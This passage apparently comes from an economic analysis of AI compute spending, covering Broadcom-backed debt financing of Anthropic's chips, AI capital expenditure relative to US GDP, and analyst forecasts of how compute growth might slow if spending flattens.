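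The details are less reassuring about the longer term, because lenders relied largely on Broadcom's credit. Of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips, Broadcom, which supplies them, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which is also repaid after the rest. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028. At the cost of the first deal, which covered slightly more than one gigawatt, that could require almost $700 billion, and suppliers would have to cover most losses on about $600 billion of it to give lenders the same protection.

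The size of the economy sets a looser limit on spending. AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI equates to about 3% of US GDP. That is already more than the 2.2% the Apollo program took, although much of the AI money comes from sales in other countries. If capex grew 70% a year, it would reach a quarter of current US GDP in four years. In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that AI data center spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027, but that the leading developer's compute would still grow only 3.4-fold a year.

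Analysts expect the surge to end much sooner. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is for capex of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. If capex were flat and compute per dollar kept improving by 32% to 49% a year, the amount of compute added each year would grow by only 32% to 49%, instead of 2.5-fold. The total stock would grow faster than that for a while. If it tripled in the year before capex flattened, compute per dollar then improved by 40% a year and nothing was retired, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first flat year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

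Frontier runs could stay on the fivefold trend for some time after that, but their share of the world's chips would have to rise even faster than it would if sales kept growing at today's rate. The analysts may also be too cautious, since they raised their forecast for 2026 capex from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July of that year.
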